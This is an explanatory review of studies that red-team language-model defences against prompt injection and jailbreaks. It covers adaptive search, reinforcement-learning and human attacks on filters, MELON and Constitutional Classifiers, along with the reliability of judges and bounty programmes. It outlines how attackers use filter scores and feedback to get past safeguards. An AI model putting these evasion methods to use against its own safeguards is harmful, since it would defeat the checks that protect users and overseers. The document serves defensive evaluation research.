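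- Filters are separate classifiers that scan text for attacks. The study covers Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and treats a failure to do so as a sign of an attack. MELON runs the agent twice and compares its actions.

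The attackers' access ranges from white-box to seeing only the system's text, and all have plenty of computation. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work.

The *gradient* attacker is GCG, the automated search that Derya and Sunar also used. Nasr and colleagues tried it only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time. They consider gradient attacks on text unreliable in general.

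The *reinforcement-learning* attacker is a language model with no safety training. It proposes a text, receives the defended system's response and a score, and tries again. Each session has five rounds, and each test case has 32 sessions. Training then makes the attacker more likely to produce the kinds of text that scored well. Nasr and colleagues also gave this attacker the section of each defence's paper that explains how the defence works.

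The *search* attacker keeps a varied pool of its best attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites some of them, a second model scores the results from 1 to 10, and the cycle repeats for up to 800 queries to the defended system. When the defence was a filter, the attacker also received the filter's confidence score and decision after every attempt. The score showed whether a blocked text had come closer to passing, whereas a chatbot's user would see only a refusal. Anyone can get such scores by running a private copy of a filter with public weights, but outsiders can't do this with Model Armor because it is proprietary.

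The *human* attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the next table, the earlier results for Circuit Breakers, MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel come from the original papers. Nasr and colleagues obtained the other earlier results by running a fixed attack supplied with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work such as handling email and booking travel. The AgentDojo results are for agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

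| Defence | Earlier result | New ASR | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | Search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | Search |
| RPO | – | 98% | Reinforcement learning |
| Circuit Breakers | 3.8% (average, Llama 3) | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | – | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% | Search |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | Search |
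| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | Search |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | Search |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | Search |
| Data Sentinel | Almost no attacks missed | Over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) | Reinforcement learning |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | Search |

The fixed attack was too weak to be a useful test of the defences. It succeeded on only 30% of cases when Gemini 2.5 Pro had no defence, and on none when the agent used GPT-5 Mini. A tester who used this attack on GPT-5 Mini would have recorded a 0% success rate for every defence, even one that did nothing. The search attack succeeded on 75% of cases against the same undefended model.

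Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring method, so a high score may be weak evidence that a defence failed. On StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo the phrase. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

### What the contest adds

Participants in the contest attacked AgentDojo agents and could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission. The organisers did not tell them that a defence might be present, so the participants were not strictly adaptive attackers, though they could adjust to what they saw.

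Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search attack succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them might try the same combination and the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

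The share of individual submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of a defence's strength. Against an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. PromptGuard can only block text, so it is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. More likely, the two challenges drew different people, or participants reused on one challenge what they had learned on the other.

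### MELON with and without knowledge of the defence

For most of the twelve defences, the new attacks searched harder, had more tries and received more feedback than the old ones, and they often used knowledge of the defence too. The tests of MELON separate the effects of some of these differences.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) base their defence, *MELON*, on the idea that the actions of an agent under an attacker's control no longer depend on the user's request. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's meetings, and a calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email a stranger. MELON runs the agent once as normal, then again with the same calendar text but with the user's request replaced by a neutral task that should need no tools. If the agent sends the email in both runs, the instruction probably came from the calendar.

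More exactly, MELON raises an alarm if

sim(c, h) > θ

for any action c in the normal run and any action h in the masked run so far, where sim measures how similar two actions are and θ is a threshold. It stores the earlier actions of the masked run because that run has no user task to finish first, and may reach the attacker's task sooner. In the original tests, MELON combined with an extra defensive prompt had an ASR of 0.32% on GPT-4o.

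An attacker has to make the agent perform the malicious action in the normal run but nothing similar in the masked run. Nasr and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters:

| Attack on MELON with Llama 3.3 | ASR |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 23% |
| Search, without knowledge of MELON | 76% |
| Search, with full knowledge of MELON | 95% |

(The 89% in the earlier table is the result with Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

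Using search instead of a fixed attack raised the success rate against MELON by 53 percentage points, and knowledge of the defence added another 19. The second increase was also large, because it cut the share of attacks that failed from 24% to 5%.

The attacker without knowledge of MELON still ran its search against the defended system, so it could learn from failures and, by chance, find texts that worked only in the normal run. This may be why knowing the defence mattered less here than in the JBShield experiments. But these are single results on one defence and one model, and Nasr and colleagues say that the search attack's results vary a good deal from run to run.

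The search attack also went beyond MELON's threat model by using the agent's responses as feedback. Zhu and colleagues assume that attackers can plant text for the agent to read but cannot see the model's inputs or outputs. The 95% result therefore does not strictly refute their claim, but it is still serious because an attacker could rebuild the agent and MELON from the published description, practise on the copy and plant only the texts that worked. Athalye and colleagues avoided this kind of dispute by attacking each image defence under the threat model stated in its paper.

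### Why 71% against 90% is not a ranking

The lowest attack success rate that Nasr and colleagues report on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro is 71%, against PIGuard. The rate against Model Armor is 90%. This difference does not settle which filter is better, although the comparison is fairer than most in the study. Both filters faced the same benchmark, base model and search method, and with 80 test cases, chance alone would move each rate by about ten percentage points at most.

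PIGuard blocks more legitimate work than Model Armor. On AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its user's tasks with no defence, 59% with Model Armor and 39% with PIGuard. Model Armor might stop more attacks if its operators set it to block as much as PIGuard does. Protect AI Detector also had an ASR of 90%, but the agent completed the same 39% of tasks with it as with PIGuard, so a difference in usefulness cannot explain PIGuard's advantage over it. PIGuard seems to be the stronger of these two detectors against this search.

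The order of the defences also depends on the model behind them. These are the search attack's success rates with three base models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 100% |
| Protect AI Detector | 90% | 81% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 61% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 99% |
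| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 82% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 95% |

Spotlighting has the highest ASR of the seven defences with Gemini and the lowest with GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard ranks first or second throughout. GPT-5 Mini stops a quarter of the attacks without a defence, so a low ASR with that model is only partly due to the defence. A developer choosing a defence would want to know how much it lowers ASR on the model they use.

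Researchers who set out to disprove a claim also have little reason to continue once they have done so. For example, one of the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined blends each picture with others before classifying it. Its designers' adaptive attack had left about 57% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence. Tramèr and colleagues thought more attempts would probably lower it further, but did not run them because each took a lot of computation.

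The 71% attack success rate against PIGuard is enough to show that an attacker can usually get past it, so Nasr and colleagues did not need a better attack to make their point. A search designed around PIGuard's particular weaknesses might also have reached 90%. The difference between two such rates may reflect when the researchers stopped improving their attacks as much as how the defences work.

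Comparisons between the families are even weaker, because both the attackers and the criteria for success differed. An attack on StruQ counted as successful if the model printed a chosen phrase, an attack on Circuit Breakers if the model gave a harmful answer, and an attack on MELON if the agent carried out an unauthorised task.

The "twelve out of twelve" result also depends on the choice of defences. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail on most of the tasks they had chosen. They also say that such designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Athalye and colleagues similarly left out image defences with mathematical guarantees. These studies show that good published results are often unreliable, but they don't measure the failure rate of defences in general.

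### Does unlimited computation make the test unfair?

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. A designer might object that real attackers have limited computation, so a defence that takes a lot of computation to break may be good enough. The researchers accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as it does in cryptography, where breaking a code may need more computation than current technology can provide. But they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break it in 24 hours.

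The query counts for the search attacks support the reply. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 14 for Spotlighting, 20 for MELON and 46 for PIGuard, compared with 13 for no defence. These medians leave out the cases where the search never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty, especially for PIGuard. Even so, a person could send 46 messages by hand. The objection is stronger for the reinforcement-learning attacks, which require training a language model and running many sessions with the target.

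The reply does not address the other limits on attacking a live service, such as a provider that notices repeated attempts or a filter that hides its confidence score. An attack that needs 46 failed attempts that the provider can see could be impractical there, even if the computation costs almost nothing. The objection is therefore strongest for defences that outsiders cannot copy and practise on, which among the twelve applies most clearly to Model Armor.

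## Shared benchmarks and standard attacks

The results of Nasr and colleagues cannot be used to rank the twelve defences, partly because the attacks on them differed in kind and strength. The simplest remedy is to run the same attack on every defence, so that testers don't try harder against some than others. But an attack that ignores the classifiers may happen to get past one and not another, and the second defence will then look strong only because nobody designed an attack against it.

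Testers can instead design a separate attack for each defence. This is closer to what a capable attacker would do, but the quality of each attack depends on the tester's time, skill and ideas. A low success rate may therefore mean that the defence is strong or that the tester missed a weakness.

Luo and Han (2026) faced this choice when they compared 15 defences in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They selected their attacks on unprotected models and acknowledge that this may have missed attacks that target particular defences. Tailoring the selection to each defence would have invited accusations of cherry-picking, and running every attack on every defence would have cost too much. Their choice is defensible, but as Chouldechova and colleagues argue, using the same procedure does not by itself make two success rates comparable.

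### Two kinds of test in one paper

A paper can also mix the two approaches, using general attacks to compare defences and tailored ones to test the new defence. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a detector for altered images that attacks every image it receives and flags the ones that are easy to attack. Attackers usually keep their changes small, so an altered image tends to lie just past the boundary between two labels, and a second attack can quickly push it back across. An ordinary image usually lies further from any boundary. With one of the attacks used for detection, changing the label on MNIST took 16 queries on average for altered images and 148 for ordinary ones.

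Zhao and colleagues compared this detector with four earlier ones, using standard attacks that were not aimed at any detector. On CIFAR-10 photographs altered with Carlini and Wagner's attack, the detector's best versions had an AUROC above 0.99, while two of the earlier detectors had 0.92 and 0.98.

Zhao and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks on their own defence. An attacker who knows how the detector works can push a picture well past the boundary, though this usually requires a more visible change. The team therefore combined their detector with adversarial training and a second detector that catches large changes. They report that the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 72% to 0%.

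These two results can't be compared directly. The test against rivals used the detector alone and attacks that weren't designed to evade it, whereas the 0% is for a combination of defences under attacks designed for that combination. Neither result shows whether the detector beats its rivals against an attacker who knows which one is in place.

Running the same adaptive attack on the rivals would not settle this, because the attack is designed to get around the new detector. It pushes a picture far past the boundary, and a rival that looks for something else might catch such pictures easily. That would give the rivals an unfair advantage. Zhao and colleagues mention that other researchers had already shown most existing detectors to be ineffective, which is a good reason to distrust the rivals but doesn't measure how much better the new detector is.

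### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Image researchers eased the problem by agreeing on a strong attack that anyone could run, AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It combines four attacks, three that use gradients and one that only queries the classifier, and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds. This is the per-input rule that Athalye and colleagues recommend. AutoAttack also sets its own step sizes, so a tester cannot weaken it by choosing poor ones.

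RobustBench, a public leaderboard started the same year, applied AutoAttack to many models under fixed limits on how much an image could change. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues credit such standard attacks with largely fixing unreliable evaluations of image classifiers (*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, 2026).

One reason for this success is that the defences on the leaderboard were similar. RobustBench left out types of defence that AutoAttack handles badly, such as those that add randomness or run a separate optimisation for each image. It also accepted results from tailored attacks when these reduced a model's accuracy further, so others could correct AutoAttack's initial figure.

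Researchers still had to tailor attacks to defences outside this group, including those with dummy classes and most of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined. AutoAttack's standard version also has no objective for evading a separate detector, which is its most important limitation for testing jailbreak defences with an internal classifier.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

The first widely used jailbreak benchmarks standardised parts of the test. HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) supplied a list of harmful requests, a collection of attacks and a language model trained as a judge. JailbreakBench (Chao et al., 2024) has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, harmless counterparts, a public store of jailbreak prompts and a leaderboard.

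HarmBench and JailbreakBench improved on earlier request lists and judges. AdvBench, one such list, contained duplicate requests, and early judges often just searched a response for certain keywords. Researchers still rely on both benchmarks. Limbach and colleagues take their requests from JailbreakBench, and Luo and Han take requests from both and use HarmBench's judge.

Two studies can use the same requests and the same judge but give the attacker different knowledge of the defence or a different number of tries. Luo and Han complain that the benchmarks left researchers without a unified measure of success. Limbach and colleagues argue that jailbreak research still has no equivalent of AutoAttack. A collection of jailbreak prompts cannot fill that role, because the prompts do not adapt to the classifier being tested.

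A fixed list of requests also goes out of date. Luo and Han found that Claude Sonnet 4 answered 5% of the JailbreakBench requests within five tries without a jailbreak. They suggest that some of the requests may no longer violate developers' policies.

### Filters tested with attacks not aimed at them

Most attacks in the jailbreak literature were designed to beat a model with no filter. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how such attacks perform against systems with filters. They tested ten known attacks on seven language models and six filters, using 417 harmful requests from existing benchmarks and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. Most of the filters checked both the prompt and the answer.

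Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack can be detected by at least one filter, so earlier studies probably overestimated the danger to real systems. This is a fair criticism of studies that attacked a bare model and drew conclusions about a complete product. But as they acknowledge, it applies only to attackers who don't know about the filter.

One of the ten attacks is called "Adaptive" because its inventors adapted it to particular language models. They did not adapt it to the filter, so it was a non-adaptive attack on the filter in the sense used here. It succeeded on 99% of requests against the model Mistral 7B without a filter, but the OpenAI moderation filter let none of its prompts and answers through.

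The phrase "at least one filter" should also be read with care, because one of the six was PromptGuard. It flagged every harmless prompt in a separate test on requests without jailbreaks, so its near-perfect detection rates are worthless as evidence. Two other filters support the conclusion better. In the same test, LlamaGuard caught 96% of harmful requests and flagged 6% of harmless ones, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, caught 99% and flagged 14%. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms, since many of the harmless prompts, such as a request for a history of bomb technology, were close to harmful ones.

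Another difficulty is that the study's main tables compare an attack's success rate without a filter to a different quantity, the "pass rate", which is the share of all attack prompts that the filter misses, whether or not the model gives a harmful answer. For an attack called AutoDAN on Llama 2, the success rate is 17% and the pass rate with OpenAI's filter is 57%. The pass rate is higher because it counts many prompts that got past the filter but failed against the model. With the filter in place, the attack's success rate could not have exceeded 17%.

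A smaller experiment in the same paper aimed an attack at a filter. It used TAP, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until a judge decides that the target's answer is harmful. Xin and colleagues changed only the stopping rule, so that the search continued until the answer also passed OpenAI's filter. The target was Mistral 7B:

| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No filter | 97.6% |
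| Filter, ordinary TAP | 28.4% |
| Filter, TAP with the filter in its stopping rule | 88.3% |

The filter prevented about 71% of otherwise successful attacks from ordinary TAP, but about 10% of those from the modified version.

Xin and colleagues read this as evidence that filters increase the effort needed to jailbreak a model, since the average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4. That increase is small for an automated search. Part of the rise in success came from the extra rounds, because ordinary TAP stops as soon as the judge scores an answer as successful, even if the filter then blocks it.

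The experiment casts doubt on the detection rates in the main tables, but it covered only one attack, one filter and one model, so it doesn't provide a new ranking. If attacks of this kind lowered the other five filters' detection rates by different amounts, their order could change completely.

### Combined defences under equal rules

Real systems often use several defences together, and Luo and Han wanted to know which combinations work best. They first gave all attackers the same powers. Each attacker controls only the user's prompt, sees only the system's text, and must succeed in a single message. Attacks of the same type get the same number of tries at each request, from 5 for simple templates to 80 for attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. An attack succeeds on a request if any of its tries does.

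They also gave the plain, undisguised requests the same number of tries. With 80 tries, plain requests succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, an old open model with weak safety training. All four attacks written by language models succeeded less often, between 70% and 91% of the time. Without the plain-request baseline, those rates would have looked like evidence of clever attacks.

Luo and Han then picked five attacks that had done well on unprotected models and ran them against defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. For each defence they report the average relative reduction in the success rate,

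reduction = meanₐ [ (ASRₐ − ASR′ₐ) / ASRₐ ]

where ASRₐ is the success rate of attack a without the defence and ASR′ₐ the rate with it. They also measured how the defence affected the quality of answers to ordinary requests, on three other models.

| Defence | Average reduction in ASR | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| One guard on the prompt (WildGuard) | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Two guards on the prompt | 86.7% | −9.6% |
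| Two guards on the prompt, two on the answer | 94.6% | −7.8% |
| Two guards on the prompt, a safety reminder, three guards on the answer | 97.4% | −9.2% |

The last combination also achieved reductions of 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two newer models, with a fresh set of 200 requests. However, it rejected about 8% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to be borderline, compared with 1.2% for the two prompt guards alone.

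This comparison is well controlled, but it mostly tests how defences handle known jailbreaks. Four of the five attacks use fixed templates or strings, and in the fifth a language model rewrites the request. Luo and Han chose the five attacks for their success against models with no guard.

An attacker who knows about four guards has to get past all of them with one prompt. That may be much harder than getting past one guard, or only slightly harder if guards trained on similar data miss the same attacks. The experiment cannot show which is true, so it may overstate or understate how much combining guards helps against an informed attacker.

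The average reduction can also hide the attack that works best against a defence. Suppose five attacks each succeed on every request when there is no defence. If a defence stops four of them completely and the fifth on three quarters of requests, its average reduction is 95%, but an attacker who uses the fifth attack still succeeds on a quarter of requests. Someone choosing a defence would want to see the success rate of each attack, and of all five combined, alongside the average.

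### A candidate for a standard jailbreak attack

Limbach and colleagues try to build the standard attack that jailbreak research lacks. Their method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), is an adapting attack. It sends prompts to the defended system, has a judge score how harmful each answer is, and adjusts itself towards prompts that score higher. The procedure stays the same for every defence, and a filter counts as part of the system under attack. They set out six requirements for a standard attack:

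- **Access:** it should work with only the system's text output, since most important models are closed.
- **Transferability:** an attack fitted to some requests or models should also work on others.
- **Adaptability:** it should use the target's responses to adjust itself to different defences.
- **Applicability:** it should need little human design or engineering, and few queries that might alert the provider.
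- **Efficiency:** its total cost should be low, including any preparation and the judging of answers.
- **Harmfulness:** it should produce seriously harmful answers rather than ones that barely avoid being refusals, and it should improve with more computation.

Limbach and colleagues use "adaptive" only for attacks that people design by hand for a specific defence. They consider such attacks too laborious to use on a large scale, and aim for an "adapting" attack as a practical substitute.

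The comparison of IHO with older attacks used the JailbreakBench requests, 60 to fit the attack and 40 unseen ones to test it. Nearly every attack had 512 responses from the target for each request, counting only those that went towards the final score. IHO's settings suggest that it used about 1,500 more per request while adapting to each target. These extra responses give it an advantage over attacks that don't adapt, but they don't make a comparison of defences unfair as long as each defence faces the same procedure.

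Three of the targets were models retrained to resist attacks. One uses Circuit Breakers, and the other two, LAT and CAT, use forms of adversarial training that alter the model's internal vectors rather than its input text. The next table gives success rates on the 60 requests. "Inpainting" is essentially IHO before it adjusts to the target, and Jailbreak-R1 is another attacker based on a trained language model.

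| Attack | Circuit Breakers | LAT | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 13% | 22% | 42% |
| Inpainting | 32% | 17% | 12% |
| IHO | 62% | 55% | 57% |

Every row gives the three defences equal treatment, yet the rows disagree about which is best. Circuit Breakers looks strongest under Jailbreak-R1 and weakest under Inpainting, while CAT does the reverse. A researcher who used only one of these attacks could have published either ranking. IHO had the highest success rate against all three, but the difference between 62% and 55% is only four requests, too few to rank the defences. (The comparison may not be quite even anyway. The paper describes all three as versions of Llama 3, but its list of model files gives a version of Llama 2 for CAT.)

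Limbach and colleagues also added PolyGuard to Circuit Breakers and to Qwen 2.5, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters. PolyGuard is a separate classifier that checks prompts and answers and replaces harmful answers with a refusal.

| Target | Best result of any other attack | IHO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 92% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 with PolyGuard | 38% | 55% |
| Circuit Breakers | 32% | 62% |
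| Circuit Breakers with PolyGuard | 13% | 35% |

The PolyGuard classifier cut the best result of the other, older attacks by about 59% on both models, but it cut IHO's by only 37% on Qwen and 44% on Circuit Breakers. Testing with only the older attacks would therefore have overstated the classifier's benefit.

### How much depends on the judge

IHO's judge, StrongREJECT, scores each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is. In the figures above, an answer counts as a success if it scores above 0.8. When Limbach and colleagues lowered this threshold to 0.5, IHO's success rate on the same 60 requests rose to 100% for Circuit Breakers, LAT and CAT. It was also 100% for Circuit Breakers with PolyGuard, so the added classifier no longer appeared to help.

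Errors by the judge matter more when the attack budget is large, because false successes add up over repeated tries just as real ones do. If a judge wrongly counts 0.5% of harmless answers as successful attacks, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in 512 tries is about 92%. A defence that never gave a harmful answer would then appear to fail on most requests. Raising the judge's threshold reduces the rate of false successes, which is why Limbach and colleagues chose 0.8.

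An attack that learns from a judge may also learn to exploit its mistakes. To check for this, Limbach and colleagues had HarmBench's judge score the answers to the 40 unfamiliar requests. The two judges' scores were in fairly good agreement that IHO improved on Inpainting against LAT and CAT. They differed much more for Circuit Breakers with PolyGuard, where IHO raised the success rate from 20% to 57% according to StrongREJECT, but only from 30% to 35%, or by two requests, according to HarmBench's judge. IHO may be exploiting StrongREJECT's mistakes, or HarmBench's judge may be making errors of its own, but either way the evidence that IHO works well against this combination is weaker than StrongREJECT's scores suggest.

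Limbach and colleagues then checked answers by hand. One of them labelled answers that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. For Inpainting against Circuit Breakers, there were only 65 such answers, so the annotator labelled them all. The success rate was 36.7% by the judge's scores, about three times as high as the 11.7% by the human labels.

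This is the most extreme case in the study, it concerns an older attack rather than IHO, and it depends on one person's labels. Where there were too many answers to label, the researchers labelled about a hundred and estimated a corrected success rate from them:

corrected ASR = mean [ 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ ]

Here p is the share of the judge's positives that the person found harmful, K is the number of positives for a request, and the mean is over requests. If p is 30%, a request with one positive counts as 0.3 of a success, and one with ten counts as 0.97. The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge makes the same mistake about all ten answers to a request, the true value is 0, not 0.97. Limbach and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be correlated and do not present the corrected rate as a guaranteed lower bound.

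After correction, IHO still clearly outperformed Inpainting, and its success rate fell most on Circuit Breakers. That defence often produces broken text instead of a refusal, and Limbach and colleagues found that several judges they tried scored such text, or even an empty answer, as a successful attack. A judge can therefore overstate attack success more for one defence than for another, even when the same judge scores both.

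### Can an adapting attack replace a designed one?

Attacks succeed more often when they adapt to the whole defended system. Against Circuit Breakers with PolyGuard, IHO succeeded on 35% of requests, compared with 13% for Inpainting, without any information about how PolyGuard works. The modified TAP in Xin and colleagues' experiment improved even more when its search used the filter's decision. An attack that adapts in this way is a much better shared test than a list of old prompts.

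How close IHO comes to an attack an expert designs for one defence is harder to judge, because Limbach and colleagues did not run the two side by side. They note that Nasr and colleagues published no code and used a proprietary model as the attacker. On Circuit Breakers, Nasr and colleagues reached 100%, and IHO reached 62% at the strict threshold and 100% at the lower one, but the two studies used different judges and budgets.

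One test of IHO targeted GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model behind a content filter whose design is not public. The attack succeeded on 85% of requests after adjusting to this service, and on 92.5% after adjusting only to a version of Qwen with no added filter. Both rates are far above the 27.5% that the best older attack reached, but adjusting to the real target brought no visible benefit. The researchers attribute this to the attack having more successes to learn from on Qwen.

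If that is right, the strongest filters may reveal the least information for an adaptive attack to use. A filter that blocks nearly every attempt returns the same refusal each time, so the responses don't show which attempt came closest. Derya and Sunar did not have this problem with JBShield, because they put the detector's score into the attack's objective. An attacker who knows how a classifier works can target it from the start, while IHO has to find a way past it by trial and error.

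Providers can also stop the test. OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during early experiments, even though the researchers had a research grant for this kind of work. The researchers decided not to attack Anthropic's models for similar reasons. An attack that needs thousands of responses from its target is hard to use as the standard test on services that watch for such behaviour.

Testers therefore still need to design an attack for a defence that does well against IHO, particularly if the defence has a separate classifier. If a defence does badly, the shared attack may be enough to reject it. An attack that adapts should also stay useful for longer than a fixed one, because developers can train a classifier on any public collection of jailbreak prompts. The collection then measures little more than whether they did so. Testers can rerun the whole IHO procedure on the retrained classifier,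 and the attack may find prompts that the developers did not train on.

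## Human red-teaming and tests of deployed systems

A person attacking a live chatbot can guess how its classifier works and plan the next attempt around that guess, which a standard procedure such as IHO can't do. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the few successful attacks on Anthropic's deployed classifiers reported by early 2026 were all made by people or relied on human help.

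An outsider can't see the classifier's weights or confidence scores, and when an attempt is blocked, they learn only that it was blocked. With patience, they can still work out roughly what triggers the classifier by changing one part of a prompt at a time, but the provider can see every failed attempt and may close the account.

Developers who invite people to attack their systems usually give them more help than a real attacker would get. They also decide which kind of success earns money, so participants have little reason to try for any other kind.

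### A bounty for universal jailbreaks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large red-teaming test that Anthropic ran on a prototype of the defence. The prototype had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic made both by retraining Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find a single attack that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

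The organisers described the system's architecture to the participants but gave them only chat access, which made them limited-knowledge attackers in Carlini and Wagner's terms. For most of the programme, participants could submit an attack, learn which of its answers had met the standard for payment, and try once more. Without such feedback, a real attacker who lacked expert training would struggle to tell a correct answer from a plausible one.

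Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate using the hours participants reported and warn that it may be too high.

An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, and nine met it on more than six. When the standard was raised to full detail, no report met it on more than five questions, and the best participant met it on six across all their reports.

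One reported attack at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but it worked because of a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had fired. The researchers did not count it against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a real attacker could have exploited the error. Tests of a live system can find faults like this, which tests of a classifier alone would miss.

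Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable help with nearly all of them. They illustrate this with a simple model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their best participant. If there are N independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every one is 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps.

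In the model, the attacker has only one participant's results, and the prototype looks weaker when the reports are pooled. At the half-detail standard, four reports answered the most resistant question and more than thirty answered the easiest. Together, the reports therefore answered all ten questions, although no single report did. The prototype failed on every question under the rule that counts a request as lost if any attack in a set works.

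That probably overstates the danger, because participants exploited the grading in many of the best reports. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that met the criteria through length. Sharma and colleagues think that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

The rewording also affected a later experiment, which replayed a sample of the participants' prompts on other versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave a qualifying answer to only about 16% of them. Safety training reduced this to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Most of these prompts failed even against a model with no protection, so the defence should not be credited with stopping 99.5% of attacks.

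### The attacked system was not the practical one

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

The bounty participants never attacked this version. Its test used automatically generated attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons, and the classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to below 5%. Some of these attacks used methods that were not in the classifiers' training data, and some were designed to get past systems with classifiers, so this was a harder test than replaying old prompts. The thousands of hours of human effort and the 0.38% come from different systems, so quoting them together would describe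 a defence that nobody had tested.

In 2025, a public challenge let people attack the classifiers again. According to Davies and colleagues, participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats with a version of the system. Four participants got harmful answers to all eight target questions within seven days, and one had a universal jailbreak.

### The successor with a probe

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had people attack four systems in turn: their own version of the original design, the exchange classifier, a two-stage cascade of separate classifiers, and the production system, in which a linear probe determines what goes to the second stage. There were now eight questions, again about weapons. The researchers called an attack high-risk if it got answers that met the half-detail standard on more than five questions.

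| System | High-risk attacks found | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused | Added computation (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Participants found four attacks that got the original design to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. They found one such attack against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the other two systems. The production system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and the only high-risk vulnerability found took 30 hours to discover.

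The saving in computation is large, and no statistical argument is likely to remove it. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last row depends on a single attack. If the production system were exactly as vulnerable as the original design, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and chance alone would give one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the cascade, the figure would be 48%. (Both calculations treat queries as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is greater.)

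The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort. Participants sent about 114 queries an hour to the production system, so some may have automated their attempts. A participant who sends thousands of nearly identical prompts lowers the success rate per query without making the system any safer.

The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the rewards and the questions before testing the cascade. They argue that the choice of model matters little, because earlier work suggested that the classifiers largely determine the whole system's robustness.

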